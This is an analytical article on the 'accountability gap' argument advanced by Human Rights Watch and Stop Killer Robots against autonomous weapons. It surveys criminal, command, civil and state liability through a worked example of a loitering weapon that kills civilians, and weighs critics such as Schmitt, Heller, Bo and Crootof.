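# Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots on individual criminal accountability for autonomous weapons

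## The organisations, their reports and the idea of an accountability gap

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets using sensor data, without a human approving each attack. Since 2012 the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch and a legal clinic at Harvard Law School have argued that when such a weapon kills unlawfully, there will usually be nobody a court could convict for it. They call this an accountability gap. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, uses the argument in its campaign for a treaty on these weapons.

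### The organisations

Human Rights Watch is a non-governmental organisation that investigates human rights abuses around the world and presses governments to end them. Before its Arms Division took up autonomous weapons, it worked on disarmament campaigns that helped bring about the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its partner, the International Human Rights Clinic, is part of Harvard Law School, and students work on the clinic's cases and reports alongside experienced lawyers.

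The lawyer Bonnie Docherty wrote the main reports on accountability. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes her as both a lecturer on law at Harvard and senior arms adviser at Human Rights Watch.

The coalition began at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. According to the launch announcement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), as it was then called, representatives of seven non-governmental organisations set it up, and a steering committee of nine organisations was running it by the public launch in London the following April. The committee included Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (a group of scientists, ethicists and lawyers), the Nobel Women's Initiative and the British group Article 36. Stop Killer Robots describes Amnesty International as a co-founder,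 although Amnesty was not on that first committee. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was the first coordinator, and Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition until 2021.

Membership of the Stop Killer Robots coalition has grown steadily. Steve Goose counted about 50 member groups in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014). Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) put the number at 270, and by June 2026 the coalition's home page, *Less autonomy. More humanity*, gave a figure of more than 300.

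The coalition raised accountability at its launch, asking whether the law would hold a commander, a programmer or the maker of some component answerable for what a robot did. It also worried that machines would lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians, that states might race to acquire the weapons, and that governments might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers.

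### Which weapons the argument concerns

Some autonomous weapons systems have been in service for years. A standard example is the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships. After the crew switches it on, it detects incoming missiles and fires at them without human approval. A remotely piloted drone is different because a person chooses the target and decides to fire.

Software that sifts intelligence data and recommends targets to officers is not an autonomous weapons system either. The tool may be wrong, and the officer may trust it too readily, but a court would still be judging a person who chose to attack. Human Rights Watch keeps the two subjects apart in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which lists its research on autonomous weapons separately from its research on the digital tools Israel has used in Gaza.

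The early reports used a narrower term, "fully autonomous weapon", for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. By the campaign's standard, people have meaningful control when they understand the weapon, can predict what it will do and stop it, and limit where, when and against what they use it. A supervisor who could in theory intervene, but has too little time or information to do so, does not have meaningful control.

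The difference between the two terms affects which weapons the argument covers. In Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), Docherty wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and treated Phalanx as a precursor. Under the definition Human Rights Watch adopted later, Phalanx is an autonomous weapons system. The 2015 argument that nobody could be held accountable therefore concerned future weapons without meaningful control, not every weapon that picks its own targets.

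### Why a machine can commit a "criminal act" but not a crime

A crime requires both an act and a state of mind, called the mental element or *mens rea*, which is usually intent or knowledge. A gunner who fires on a bus he knows is full of civilians commits a war crime, but if he has made proper checks and honestly believes it is a troop carrier, he normally commits no crime, even though the same people die.

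The rules that the knowing gunner breaks belong to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It obliges armed forces to spare civilians, and it forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. When someone breaks these rules, international law offers three main ways of assigning responsibility:

- **Direct responsibility** is criminal liability for committing, ordering or planning a crime oneself.
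- **Command responsibility** is the criminal liability of a superior who knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.
- **State responsibility** is the liability of a state, as opposed to a person, for breaching international law. It sends nobody to prison.

Suppose an autonomous weapon takes the gunner's place. An army launches it to hunt armoured vehicles along a road, and it destroys the bus. Docherty calls this a "criminal act", meaning conduct that would be a crime if someone did it with the required state of mind. A weapon could also fire on civilians, kill a surrendering soldier or launch a disproportionate attack. Each of these matches an act that the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, lists among war crimes. But the weapon lacks the required state of mind, so on this account it commits a criminal act without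 committing a crime.

The definition is wide, perhaps wider than it looks, because some of the "criminal acts" of machines will be the counterparts of mistakes for which a human soldier would also go free. The gunner who honestly mistook the bus for a troop carrier did something that would have been a crime with intent, but few people would say that his acquittal exposed a gap in the law. Docherty's stronger point is that with a fully autonomous weapon, no person selects and attacks the target. Until now someone always has, and a court could ask what that person knew and intended.

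Could the court try the machine instead? Human Rights Watch gave three reasons why it could not:

1. **No intent.** The weapon is not a moral agent, so it cannot form the intention that turns a criminal act into a crime.
2. **No jurisdiction.** International criminal courts generally try only "natural persons", which means human beings.
3. **No capacity to be punished.** A machine cannot suffer, and it cannot grasp that a penalty is a penalty or learn from it.

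The rule about jurisdiction is the weakest of these reasons because, as Docherty conceded, states could change it by amending a treaty. The argument therefore rests mainly on intent and punishment. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) added that a court might order engineers to rewrite the software of a "convicted" robot, but that this would probably not satisfy victims who wanted retribution. Little of the later controversy has been about whether the weapon itself can be held responsible. Most critics of the accountability argument think that the humans around the weapon are already answerable, or that accountability matters less than how many people the weapon kills.

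### From philosophy to a series of legal reports

Philosophers had described the problem before any campaign took it up. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), wrote about learning machines in general. The maker of an ordinary machine can foresee what it will do, and so can fairly be blamed when it does harm. Matthias argued that this does not hold for a machine that keeps changing its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, because neither the maker nor the user can predict it well enough to control it.

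Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He started from the moral premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that the programmer cannot foresee what a truly autonomous system will choose, that the commander does not control the choice, and that nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Docherty later cited his point about punishment.

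Human Rights Watch and the clinic turned this philosophical question, whether it would be fair to blame the commander, into a claim about law. A legal gap may be wider than a moral one, because a prosecutor has to prove each element of an offence and can fail even where most people would think the commander blameworthy. It is also easier to close, since legislators can write new offences.

The first report, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), appeared a month after the coalition's founding meeting. It briefly considered holding the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot accountable, and found serious difficulties with each. In the accompanying release, Human Rights Watch warned that a lack of accountability would weaken the law's power to deter violations and would deny victims meaningful retributive justice. The two organisations were already calling for a treaty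 that would absolutely prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The demand for a ban thus came before the detailed legal analysis, and it rested on several objections besides the lack of accountability.

*Mind the Gap* provided that analysis in April 2015. Docherty examined whether a court could convict people involved with the weapon, through direct or command responsibility, and then whether victims could sue for damages instead. For the lawsuits, she relied mainly on US law, reasoning that victims who could not win in such a litigious country were unlikely to win elsewhere.

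Her conclusion was more qualified than the campaign's slogans. She thought a person who deliberately used such a weapon to murder civilians could be convicted, but she expected the humans to escape conviction in most other cases. She also granted that one could assign responsibility "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon, but thought that personal accountability, the condemnation of a particular offender, would be missing.

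By the end of 2016, opponents of a ban had criticised the argument, and *Making the Case* replied to 16 of their contentions. It was timed for a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. CCW members decide by consensus. Two of the contentions bear directly on accountability.

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman objected that it would be wrong to give up a real reduction in battlefield deaths for the sake of an "a priori principle" that there must always be a human to blame. Human Rights Watch replied that accountability deters future violations and gives victims redress, and that treaties require it. This is a fair answer to the charge that the principle is merely abstract, but if an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, one would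 still have to weigh the lives saved against the trials that could not take place. Human Rights Watch avoided this trade-off by doubting the premise, arguing elsewhere in the same report that the weapons would probably be unable to comply reliably with the law.

Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, raised a different objection, that a lack of human control over a particular engagement does not mean that no human is responsible for what the weapon does. Human Rights Watch replied by restating the 2015 analysis, though not entirely consistently. In the headline of its reply, it described the obstacles to holding anyone responsible as "insurmountable", but in the text it said that humans would escape responsibility "in most cases" and accepted that people who meant to commit a crime could be convicted. The legal reasoning supports the more limited claim in the text.

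*A Hazard to Human Rights*, published in April 2025 with Docherty again as lead author, returned to the human rights version of the argument, which the two organisations had first set out in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014). The 2014 report focused on the right to life, human dignity and the right to a remedy, which entitles people whose rights have been violated to redress. The 2025 report added three more obligations and principles, among them the right to privacy. Human Rights Watch again argued that the accountability gap would contravene the right to a remedy.

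Human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war, so this version of the argument covers police forces as well as armies, in both 2014 and 2025. The 2025 report also described an obstacle specific to systems built on artificial intelligence, beyond their general unpredictability. It said that operators often cannot reconstruct how a deep learning system reached its output, so they are poorly placed to foresee or prevent a wrongful attack.

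Basing the argument on human rights law creates a difficulty, however, because the right to a remedy includes compensation and guarantees that the violation will not happen again, as well as prosecution. A state that paid the families of the people on the bus and withdrew the weapon would have provided part of the remedy, even if no one went to prison. Anyone who wants to show that this is still inadequate has to argue that punishment does something for victims and the public that these other measures cannot.

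### The argument in outline

The reports do not make the accountability gap carry the whole case for a treaty. In 2015 Docherty wrote that the limits on assigning responsibility "bolster the call for a ban", which leaves room for the moral and humanitarian objections to do much of the work. Taken by itself, the argument also combines three claims that can come apart: that there is a gap in criminal liability, that nothing else can fill it, and that it justifies a ban. Someone might accept that most commanders would be acquitted and still think it enough for the state to pay. Someone else might find payment inadequate, but prefer a new criminal offence to a prohibition. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

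1. Serious violations of international law require the punishment of a responsible person.
2. No court can punish the machine.
3. The humans around the machine, from its operator and commander to its programmer and manufacturer, would usually escape conviction.
4. No other form of liability is an adequate substitute for punishing a person.

Conclusion: therefore, states should prohibit such weapons by treaty.

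## Criminal responsibility of operators, programmers and commanders

Whether the operators, programmers and commanders of a fully autonomous weapon would escape conviction depends on what they did, what they knew and which court tries them. Suppose a commander is fighting insurgents who drive armed pickup trucks through a busy district. On his orders, an operator launches a loitering weapon each morning. This is a small aircraft that circles until its sensors match a vehicle to its target profile, then dives into it. A contractor's engineers wrote the software. The weapons destroy a farmer's pickup on Monday, a delivery van on Tuesday and a minibus on Wednesday, killing only civilians. Nobody intended these deaths or approved the individual strikes.

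The commander's knowledge can vary. He may be unaware of any fault in the weapon, or he may have read a test report that gives its error rate. He may also be unaware at first and then hear about Monday's strike that evening.

### Direct responsibility and the decision to deploy

A commander who orders a crime is directly responsible for it, but the commander in the example ordered a launch, not an attack on a minibus. In 2015, Human Rights Watch considered his position by comparing the weapon to a soldier and to a rifle. If it resembles a soldier, the commander is not directly responsible for acts he did not order, and if it resembles a rifle, the person using it is still unlikely to have foreseen that it would hit civilians. Either way, the only human decision a court could judge is the deployment, and Human Rights Watch concluded that this would be criminal only if the person deploying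 the weapon intended a crime, such as wilfully killing civilians. Programmers would usually escape responsibility too, because they might neither intend nor foresee the attack.

Critics agree that the court should examine the deployment, but they expect it to find more grounds for criminal liability there. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, responded to the campaign's first report, from 2012. He thought it unlikely that anyone would program a weapon to commit war crimes. He thought a more likely defendant was an operator who uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants in a place where the two are mixed. He held that such an operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as does any commander who orders the attack.

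In its 2015 report, Human Rights Watch complained that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees" adequate accountability. Dunlap (2016), in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, replied that nobody can guarantee it, but that the law already contains sufficient tools because the rules for other weapons also apply to autonomous ones. He is right to object to the word "guarantees", since no branch of criminal law meets that standard. That leaves open whether a prosecutor could make those tools work in the minibus case.

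Schmitt's example is itself difficult because, as Marta Bo pointed out in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the main treaties do not define a separate war crime of striking military and civilian targets without distinction. Bo is an international criminal law specialist at the Asser Institute in The Hague. Both the Rome Statute and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, criminalise attacks directed at civilians and attacks that cause disproportionate harm. International judges have therefore treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo finds this awkward because the crime consists of aiming at civilians, and a person who fires indiscriminately has failed to aim.

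Proof is also a problem. Human Rights Watch observed that the operator and the programmer each give the weapon something like orders, and that each could blame the other. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), an international lawyer who defends the use of autonomous weapons, thinks this worry is overstated. He argues that a deliberate order to kill civilians would probably leave a trace in the machine's system, and that the more people take part, the more likely it is that one of them knew about the danger. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones, and the programmer who tested it knows about the flaw but the officer who activates it does not. Heller says that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

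That last step is doubtful, because aiding and abetting normally requires someone else to have committed a crime, and Heller's officer committed none. Article 25 of the Rome Statute also requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A prosecutor might do better to argue that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent person, which the same article allows, but would then have to prove the programmer's own intent or knowledge.

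### How much the commander has to know

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court can convict only a person who acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who is practically certain that his weapon will kill civilians unlawfully can therefore be guilty even if he regrets it. Human Rights Watch's test for direct responsibility, deploying the weapon "intending to commit a crime", seems narrower, although elsewhere in the same chapter it allowed for "criminal intent or at least knowledge".

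The harder question is whether a court can convict someone for recklessness, meaning that they saw a risk of killing civilians and took it anyway. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", and Bo notes that lawyers have interpreted this to include recklessness. The leading case is that of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the prosecution had to show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, according to the extract published by the Case Matrix Network, an online collection of international criminal law. In a later case, *Prlić*, the tribunal read *Galić* as covering *dolus eventualis* (roughly, foreseeing a result as likely and accepting it) but not mere negligence.

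The International Criminal Court has been stricter. Bo reads its current case law as excluding recklessness, though disagreement remains about *dolus eventualis*. Even the authority of the Yugoslavia cases is open to argument, and *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) treats the question as unsettled. Human Rights Watch set the mental element too high for a court that follows *Galić*, but came close to the standard the International Criminal Court now applies.

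Suppose the commander's test report shows that, in traffic like the district's, one attack in twenty hits a civilian vehicle by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, over three attacks and about 95 per cent over sixty. The commander can therefore be nearly certain that a long campaign will kill civilians by mistake, even while unsure about any single strike.

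Under Human Rights Watch's test he is not criminally responsible, because he does not want to hit civilians. A court following *Galić* could convict him for all three days if it finds that he foresaw the deaths and accepted them. At the International Criminal Court, 14 per cent is far from something that "will occur". Ninety-five per cent is much closer, but his lawyers would argue that near-certainty about a campaign is not knowledge about one minibus, and that every bomb has a known failure rate. Nobody can say how judges would respond. Bo (2025) observed in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that there had been no prosecutions for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems.

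Lowering the standard might help less than expected. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argued for including recklessness and *dolus eventualis* in the crime of attacking civilians, since they better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly risks civilian lives. But she concluded that even these lower standards would not be met in most scenarios, because working with the machine changes what its users perceive and understand. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and an operator who trusts the system may not be aware of it. This reasoning supports Human Rights Watch's conclusion better than the organization's own argument does, because it does not depend on the strictest reading of intent.

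Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, also accepts that there is a gap, since autonomous weapons might sink a cruise ship or bring down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. But she thinks nobody should face criminal liability in such a case, because criminal law ought to punish only culpable people.

### Command responsibility

If the commander is not directly responsible, a prosecutor might accuse him of failing to control his subordinates. Human Rights Watch tested this by treating the weapon as if it were a subordinate soldier, and found four obstacles:

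1. **No underlying crime.** A superior answers for a crime that a subordinate has committed in full. The weapon has no mental state, so it commits none.
2. **No knowledge.** The commander must know of the crime, or have information alarming enough to require an inquiry. A weapon that does not announce its targets gives him no advance knowledge of them.
3. **No ability to prevent or punish.** Nobody can punish a machine, and it may attack too fast for anyone to interrupt. Judges who know little about robotics might also hesitate to reject a commander's claim that he could not have foreseen its behaviour.
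4. **No effective control.** Formal authority is not enough. A lost communications link or a software fault might leave the commander unable in practice to call off an attack.

Most scholars, including defenders of the weapons, accept that command responsibility cannot apply without a crime by a subordinate. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, adds that the doctrine concerns a relationship between people. When the International Criminal Court tried the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, the judges listed signs of effective control, including the power to promote, discipline and investigate members of the force. These powers make little sense when applied to a weapon such as an aircraft filled with explosives. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) are among a minority who disagree. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, they compare a human's control over an autonomous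 weapon to a commander's control over troops. According to Spadaro, they base the comparison on people's ability to withdraw or redirect both. Spadaro replies that commanders make such decisions about every weapon in their arsenal.

Her reply also weakens Human Rights Watch's presentation. A cruise missile would fail all the tests for a subordinate too, and nobody thinks this shows a gap in the law of command responsibility. If the loitering weapon is simply a weapon, the doctrine applies to the humans who use it. As Heller points out, when an operator commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon, the operator's commander answers for it under the ordinary rules. The prosecutor doesn't need to identify the operator. In the *Orić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges held that the prosecutor need only show that the culprits belonged to a group under the superior's control. Shifting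 blame within a unit would therefore not protect its commander. But some human in the unit must still have committed a crime, and Heller concedes that command responsibility also fails where nobody had the required state of mind.

In its 2015 analysis, Human Rights Watch relied on a standard from earlier tribunals, under which a commander is not liable for negligently failing to discover crimes unless some alarming information has reached him. Article 28 of the Rome Statute also covers a military commander who "should have known" of crimes by his forces, which Heller treats as a negligence standard. A commander who never asked to see the weapon's test results might meet it, so on this element the law reaches further than Human Rights Watch allowed. This looks like a serious mistake, but the same limitation reduces its effect. Article 28 still requires a crime by the commander's forces, and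 an operator who launched the weapon in good faith has not committed one.

Heather Roff (2022) doubts that the standard suits these weapons, because a commander working with AI-enabled autonomous systems cannot meet it. She would ask whether the commander acted reasonably, and would place more responsibility on the officials who review and validate a weapon before the commander receives it.

### The accountability-free period

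Human Rights Watch thought the accountability gap would be worst before anyone knew that a weapon was faulty. A human soldier who commits a crime can face trial even if his commander had no reason to suspect him. If a fully autonomous weapon does the same thing, neither the weapon nor the commander is accountable for what happens before the commander has reason to suspect a problem. Human Rights Watch called this an "accountability-free period", in which the weapon could do this repeatedly before any human had a duty to stop it.

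Monday's strike falls within this period if the commander had no earlier warning. When the period ends depends on what counts as a warning. Human Rights Watch asked whether one robot's violation would put a commander on notice about every robot of the same model, and whether mistaking a civilian for a combatant would warn him of other kinds of failure, such as disproportionate attacks. In the example, Monday's strike seems to put the commander on notice, because the same software makes the same kind of mistake in the same district. The question would be harder if Monday's strike had happened under another commander, or if the weapon had correctly identified a military truck but failed to account for the crowd beside it.

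Human Rights Watch holds, however, that the weapon never commits a crime, so notice alone could not make the commander liable under command responsibility. The organization discussed notice only after setting that obstacle aside. The commander's *direct* responsibility does change on Monday evening, because Tuesday's launch is a new decision, made with knowledge of what the weapon did. Heller argues that an operator "could hardly plead ignorance" after continuing to use a weapon that he knew had behaved unpredictably. If Heller is right, the accountability-free period lasts only until the news arrives, though this may take weeks if the army is slow to find out who was in the pickup.

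| What the commander knew | Human Rights Watch's reading | Critics' approach, if recklessness is enough | Critics' approach at the International Criminal Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault in the weapon | Nobody is liable | Nobody, unless an engineer or tester knew of the risk and ignored it | Nobody, unless an engineer or tester was virtually certain of the deaths |
| An error rate of one in twenty | Nobody, unless he meant to kill civilians | The commander, for all three days | Probably nobody for three attacks; perhaps the commander in a long campaign |
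| Monday's strike, from that evening | Nobody for Monday; the commander afterwards only if a court overlooks the missing crime | Nobody for Monday; the commander for Tuesday and Wednesday | Nobody for Monday; the commander afterwards only if he was virtually certain of another wrongful strike |

An operator who shared the commander's knowledge would be in much the same position. The case would be different if a single weapon had stayed in the air for three days, because a court would be judging a failure to recall it rather than a new launch. Bo notes that most national legal systems allow a person to commit a crime by omission if he had a duty to act, and that Additional Protocol I obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from such omissions. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a general clause on omissions, and scholars disagree about the effect of the deletion. To be liable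 for an omission, the accused must also have been able to stop the attack.

Heller's main objection is that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. An honest mistake, like that of the gunner who took a bus for a troop carrier, is not a war crime, and on Heller's account this holds even if the belief was grossly negligent. Such mistakes are common. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

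Human Rights Watch compares the weapon with a soldier who murders, while Heller compares it with one who makes a mistake. Heller's comparison fits the weapon over the district better, because the weapon has no malice and its strikes look much more like errors. But he may exaggerate how safe the careless soldier is from criminal liability. The *Galić* trial judges would ask whether a reasonable person could have believed that the minibus was a military vehicle, and they could ask this in a gunner's case. With the loitering weapon, nobody held any belief about the minibus, so the judges could ask only whether the commander's confidence in the weapon was reasonable. In a court that takes the *Galić* wording at face value, the accountability gap could be wider for machines than for soldiers.

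In her 2025 reply to Heller, Bo granted that the law already leaves many mistakes in war unpunished, but she did not accept that this is inevitable. She also doubted that anyone can compare the two gaps, since statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and modern attacks mix human and machine errors. She expects courts to look increasingly at failures of supervision and at which risks people could foresee. With that focus, a court determined to find somebody responsible for the minibus strike might convict the nearest operator instead of the person who could have prevented it. Similarly, investigators of some aviation accidents went on blaming pilots after automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

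### Opaque systems

Human Rights Watch added the opacity of AI systems to its argument in 2025. Opacity makes the mental element of a crime harder to prove, because the operator is less able to foresee a wrongful strike. It also makes it harder to show afterwards what caused the strike, and Bo warns that with some AI methods a court may be unable to apply the usual test of causation. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) stresses that attributing a crime to a commander or programmer requires intent, knowledge or recklessness as well as a causal contribution.

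Opacity does not always help the defence, though. A commander who releases a weapon that nobody can fully explain may be unable to predict its next mistake, but he can predict that it will make some. Heller calls this "predictable unpredictability". Because the commander is aware of a risk, this could support a conviction where recklessness is enough, but it would be of little use at the International Criminal Court. Investigators might also be able to use digital logs to establish who launched the weapon and when it detected the minibus, even if nobody could explain why the software took the minibus for a target.

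### How much of the gap comes from the definition

Part of the 2015 conclusion follows from the choice of weapon. Human Rights Watch excluded any robot whose specific targets and strikes a human could effectively review and veto. This left only cases in which nobody both knew about the strike and could have stopped it, so the obstacles of knowledge and control result partly from the definition.

Schmitt's objection still applies under this definition because a person still decides to deploy the weapon. He expected autonomous weapons to attack only targets that met predetermined criteria, within areas set by human operators. Someone has to choose those limits and can choose them recklessly. Human Rights Watch's 2016 reply to him depends on the attack being unforeseen, so it is a good answer for Monday in the district, if the commander had no warning, but a much weaker one for Wednesday.

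Human Rights Watch's current definition of an autonomous weapons system is broader and includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. If the supervisor watches the weapon turn towards the minibus and does nothing, a court can examine what the supervisor knew and did. The defence would be that the supervisor had two seconds to understand the mistake and stop it.

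## Civil liability, compensation and state responsibility as substitutes

Even if the people involved with a fully autonomous weapon would usually escape conviction, other remedies might serve as substitutes. Victims could sue the army or the manufacturer, a government could compensate them without a lawsuit, or one state could hold another responsible. In 2015 Human Rights Watch rejected lawsuits and no-fault payments as inadequate, and set state responsibility aside to concentrate on personal accountability. Its case against these substitutes therefore depends heavily on what it wanted accountability to achieve.

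### What a substitute would have to achieve

Human Rights Watch wanted courts to punish individuals partly because punishment deters the offender and others who might do the same. Punishment also gives victims retribution, since condemning the offender acknowledges that the victim was wronged. Blaming a whole people can provoke revenge and obstruct reconciliation, and naming the guilty person prevents this. The organisation valued compensation too, but did not think it could replace deterrence or retribution.

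It also relied on treaties. The Fourth Geneva Convention and Additional Protocol I require states to prosecute "grave breaches", a category of serious war crimes. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to provide an effective remedy when they violate someone's rights. The UN committee that monitors the covenant has said that failing to investigate violations, and to prosecute them where appropriate, can itself breach the covenant.

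These duties support the argument less than they seem to. Human Rights Watch's examples of grave breaches, wilfully targeting civilians and launching an attack knowing it would be disproportionate, both include a mental element. If nobody had the required state of mind when the loitering weapon destroyed the minibus, there was no grave breach and the state has nobody it must prosecute. The state may still owe the families an investigation and a remedy, but the remedy need not be a trial. The treaties therefore don't require a conviction for every unlawful death, and the case against substitutes has to rest mainly on the purposes of punishment.

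### Suing the army or the manufacturer

Suppose the army in the example is American and the families of the minibus passengers sue it for negligence. They can sue the US government only where it has consented. A statute, the Federal Tort Claims Act, gives that consent for many kinds of negligence but makes exceptions, and Human Rights Watch identified three that would stand in the families' way:

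- **Discretionary function.** Nobody can sue over decisions that carry out government policy. These probably include the choice to use an autonomous weapon in a particular environment.
- **Combatant activities.** Nobody can sue over the wartime combat activities of the armed forces, and courts have applied this to undeclared wars.
- **Foreign country.** Nobody can sue over a claim that arises abroad, even if officials planned the activity in the United States.

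The contractor that wrote the software is immune under a separate defence if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor did not hide a danger it knew about. Human Rights Watch expected this defence to protect most manufacturers, because armies would help to design such complex weapons. The defence is weaker when an army buys a standard product, as it might with a cheap loitering weapon. But US courts have also extended the combat immunity to contractors, including the maker of a missile that hit friendly forces on the border between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

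Even without these immunities, the families would have to prove that the weapon was defective. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's own design. When a car's brakes fail, a court can infer such a defect, because brakes that work as designed do not fail. Human Rights Watch pointed out that a court cannot infer a defect in the same way from a civilian's death, since the law of armed conflict permits some incidental civilian deaths. Courts also appear not to have applied this doctrine to software. If the army accepted a weapon that makes one mistake in twenty attacks, the strike on the minibus may have been within the error rate it accepted.

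A *design defect* is an unreasonable danger in a product's design. Some US courts ask whether the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, but they have found even cruise control too complicated for that test. Others weigh the product's risks against its benefits and look for a safer alternative design or an inadequate warning. Few comparable weapons would exist at first, and a manufacturer could hardly give specific warnings about unpredictable behaviour. Human Rights Watch also thought judges would see the military buyer that set the specifications as the proper defendant, but the families cannot sue that buyer.

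This is a persuasive account of American law, but a weaker guide to other countries than Human Rights Watch assumed. American courts may be unusually protective of the armed forces, even if they are generous to people injured by cars. Human Rights Watch itself mentioned a 2013 British judgment that let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue their government, though not over decisions made in the heat of battle. In the same year the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of three Muslim men whom its peacekeepers had sent out of their compound at Srebrenica. These cases show that a government's liability for its armed forces varies between countries, but neither concerned civilians killed in an attack, so the minibus families might well lose in London or The Hague too.

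However, the families were not free to sue in whichever country's courts were most favorable to their case. In 2012 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, held that a state is immune from civil suits in another country's courts, even over serious violations of international law.

### Paying without proof of fault

A no-fault scheme would avoid most of these obstacles. The families would file a claim with the government that used the weapon, show that the weapon had harmed them, and receive money or other help without having to prove negligence or a defect. Governments already compensate people injured by vaccines this way.

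Human Rights Watch doubted that many governments would agree to a no-fault compensation scheme. It also thought that such schemes suit products that are dangerous but socially valuable, and that autonomous weapons had not been shown to have such value. Finally, it argued that compensation is different from accountability, which involves deterrence, moral blame and recognition that someone has wronged the victim.

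The first objection is odd coming from an organisation that wants the same governments to give up the weapons. Many of them already pay some victims voluntarily. Crootof cites a figure of about $32 million that the United States paid to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and spring 2007. The second objection depends on the separate dispute about whether autonomous weapons would protect civilians better than soldiers do. The third is more serious, although it conflates deterrence with blame. A government that had to pay for every wrongful death would have some reason to use the weapon less if the payments were large enough to matter, which $32 million over about six years of two wars probably was not.

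### State responsibility and "war torts"

State responsibility differs from a no-fault scheme because it treats the harm as a wrong. A state that breaches international law must make full reparation, which can include an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach as well as money. Human Rights Watch itself thought that one could assign state responsibility "relatively easily". In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) argues that military AI raises no unique problems for the law of state responsibility, even if it complicates individual responsibility. In 2022 the states in the CCW's expert group affirmed that a state is internationally responsible for its wrongful acts, including any that involve autonomous weapons.

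State responsibility requires an act that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is easy when the state's own army launches the weapon, but breach is harder to establish, so "relatively easily" is still too optimistic. If the army tested the weapon properly, took every feasible precaution and hit the minibus anyway, its lawyers would argue that it had broken no rule.

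Crootof proposes a category of "war torts", serious violations of international humanitarian law for which a state must answer whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime. For autonomous weapons she would make the state's liability strict, so that victims would not have to argue over fault. The law often treats people who keep dangerous animals the same way. If liability depended on negligence, a state that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing and the victims' families would bear the loss. Under strict liability the state would pay however careful it had been, so it would have a reason to limit how often it used the weapon as well as to use it carefully. The state could still defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

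It is unclear whether the proposal would cover the minibus. Crootof defines a war tort as a violation, but her reasons for strict liability apply equally to accidents that violate nothing. Michael Reisman, an international lawyer whom she cites, had suggested a simpler rule: states should compensate injured civilians whether or not the attack was lawful. That would certainly cover the minibus, but it would also cover the lawful incidental deaths that every army causes, so states would resist it even more.

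Enforcement is a problem even where the breach is clear. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Problem of State Accountability*, Hammond (2015) prefers state liability to individual liability because the state is best placed to reduce violations and seems the most morally culpable party. But he concludes that the present international system is ill-equipped to hold states accountable for their weapons. In 2016, Crootof counted only 72 of the UN's 193 members as subject to the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. She suggests a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue on behalf of victims whose own governments would not. The precedents are discouraging, because states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage and few have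 entered into force.

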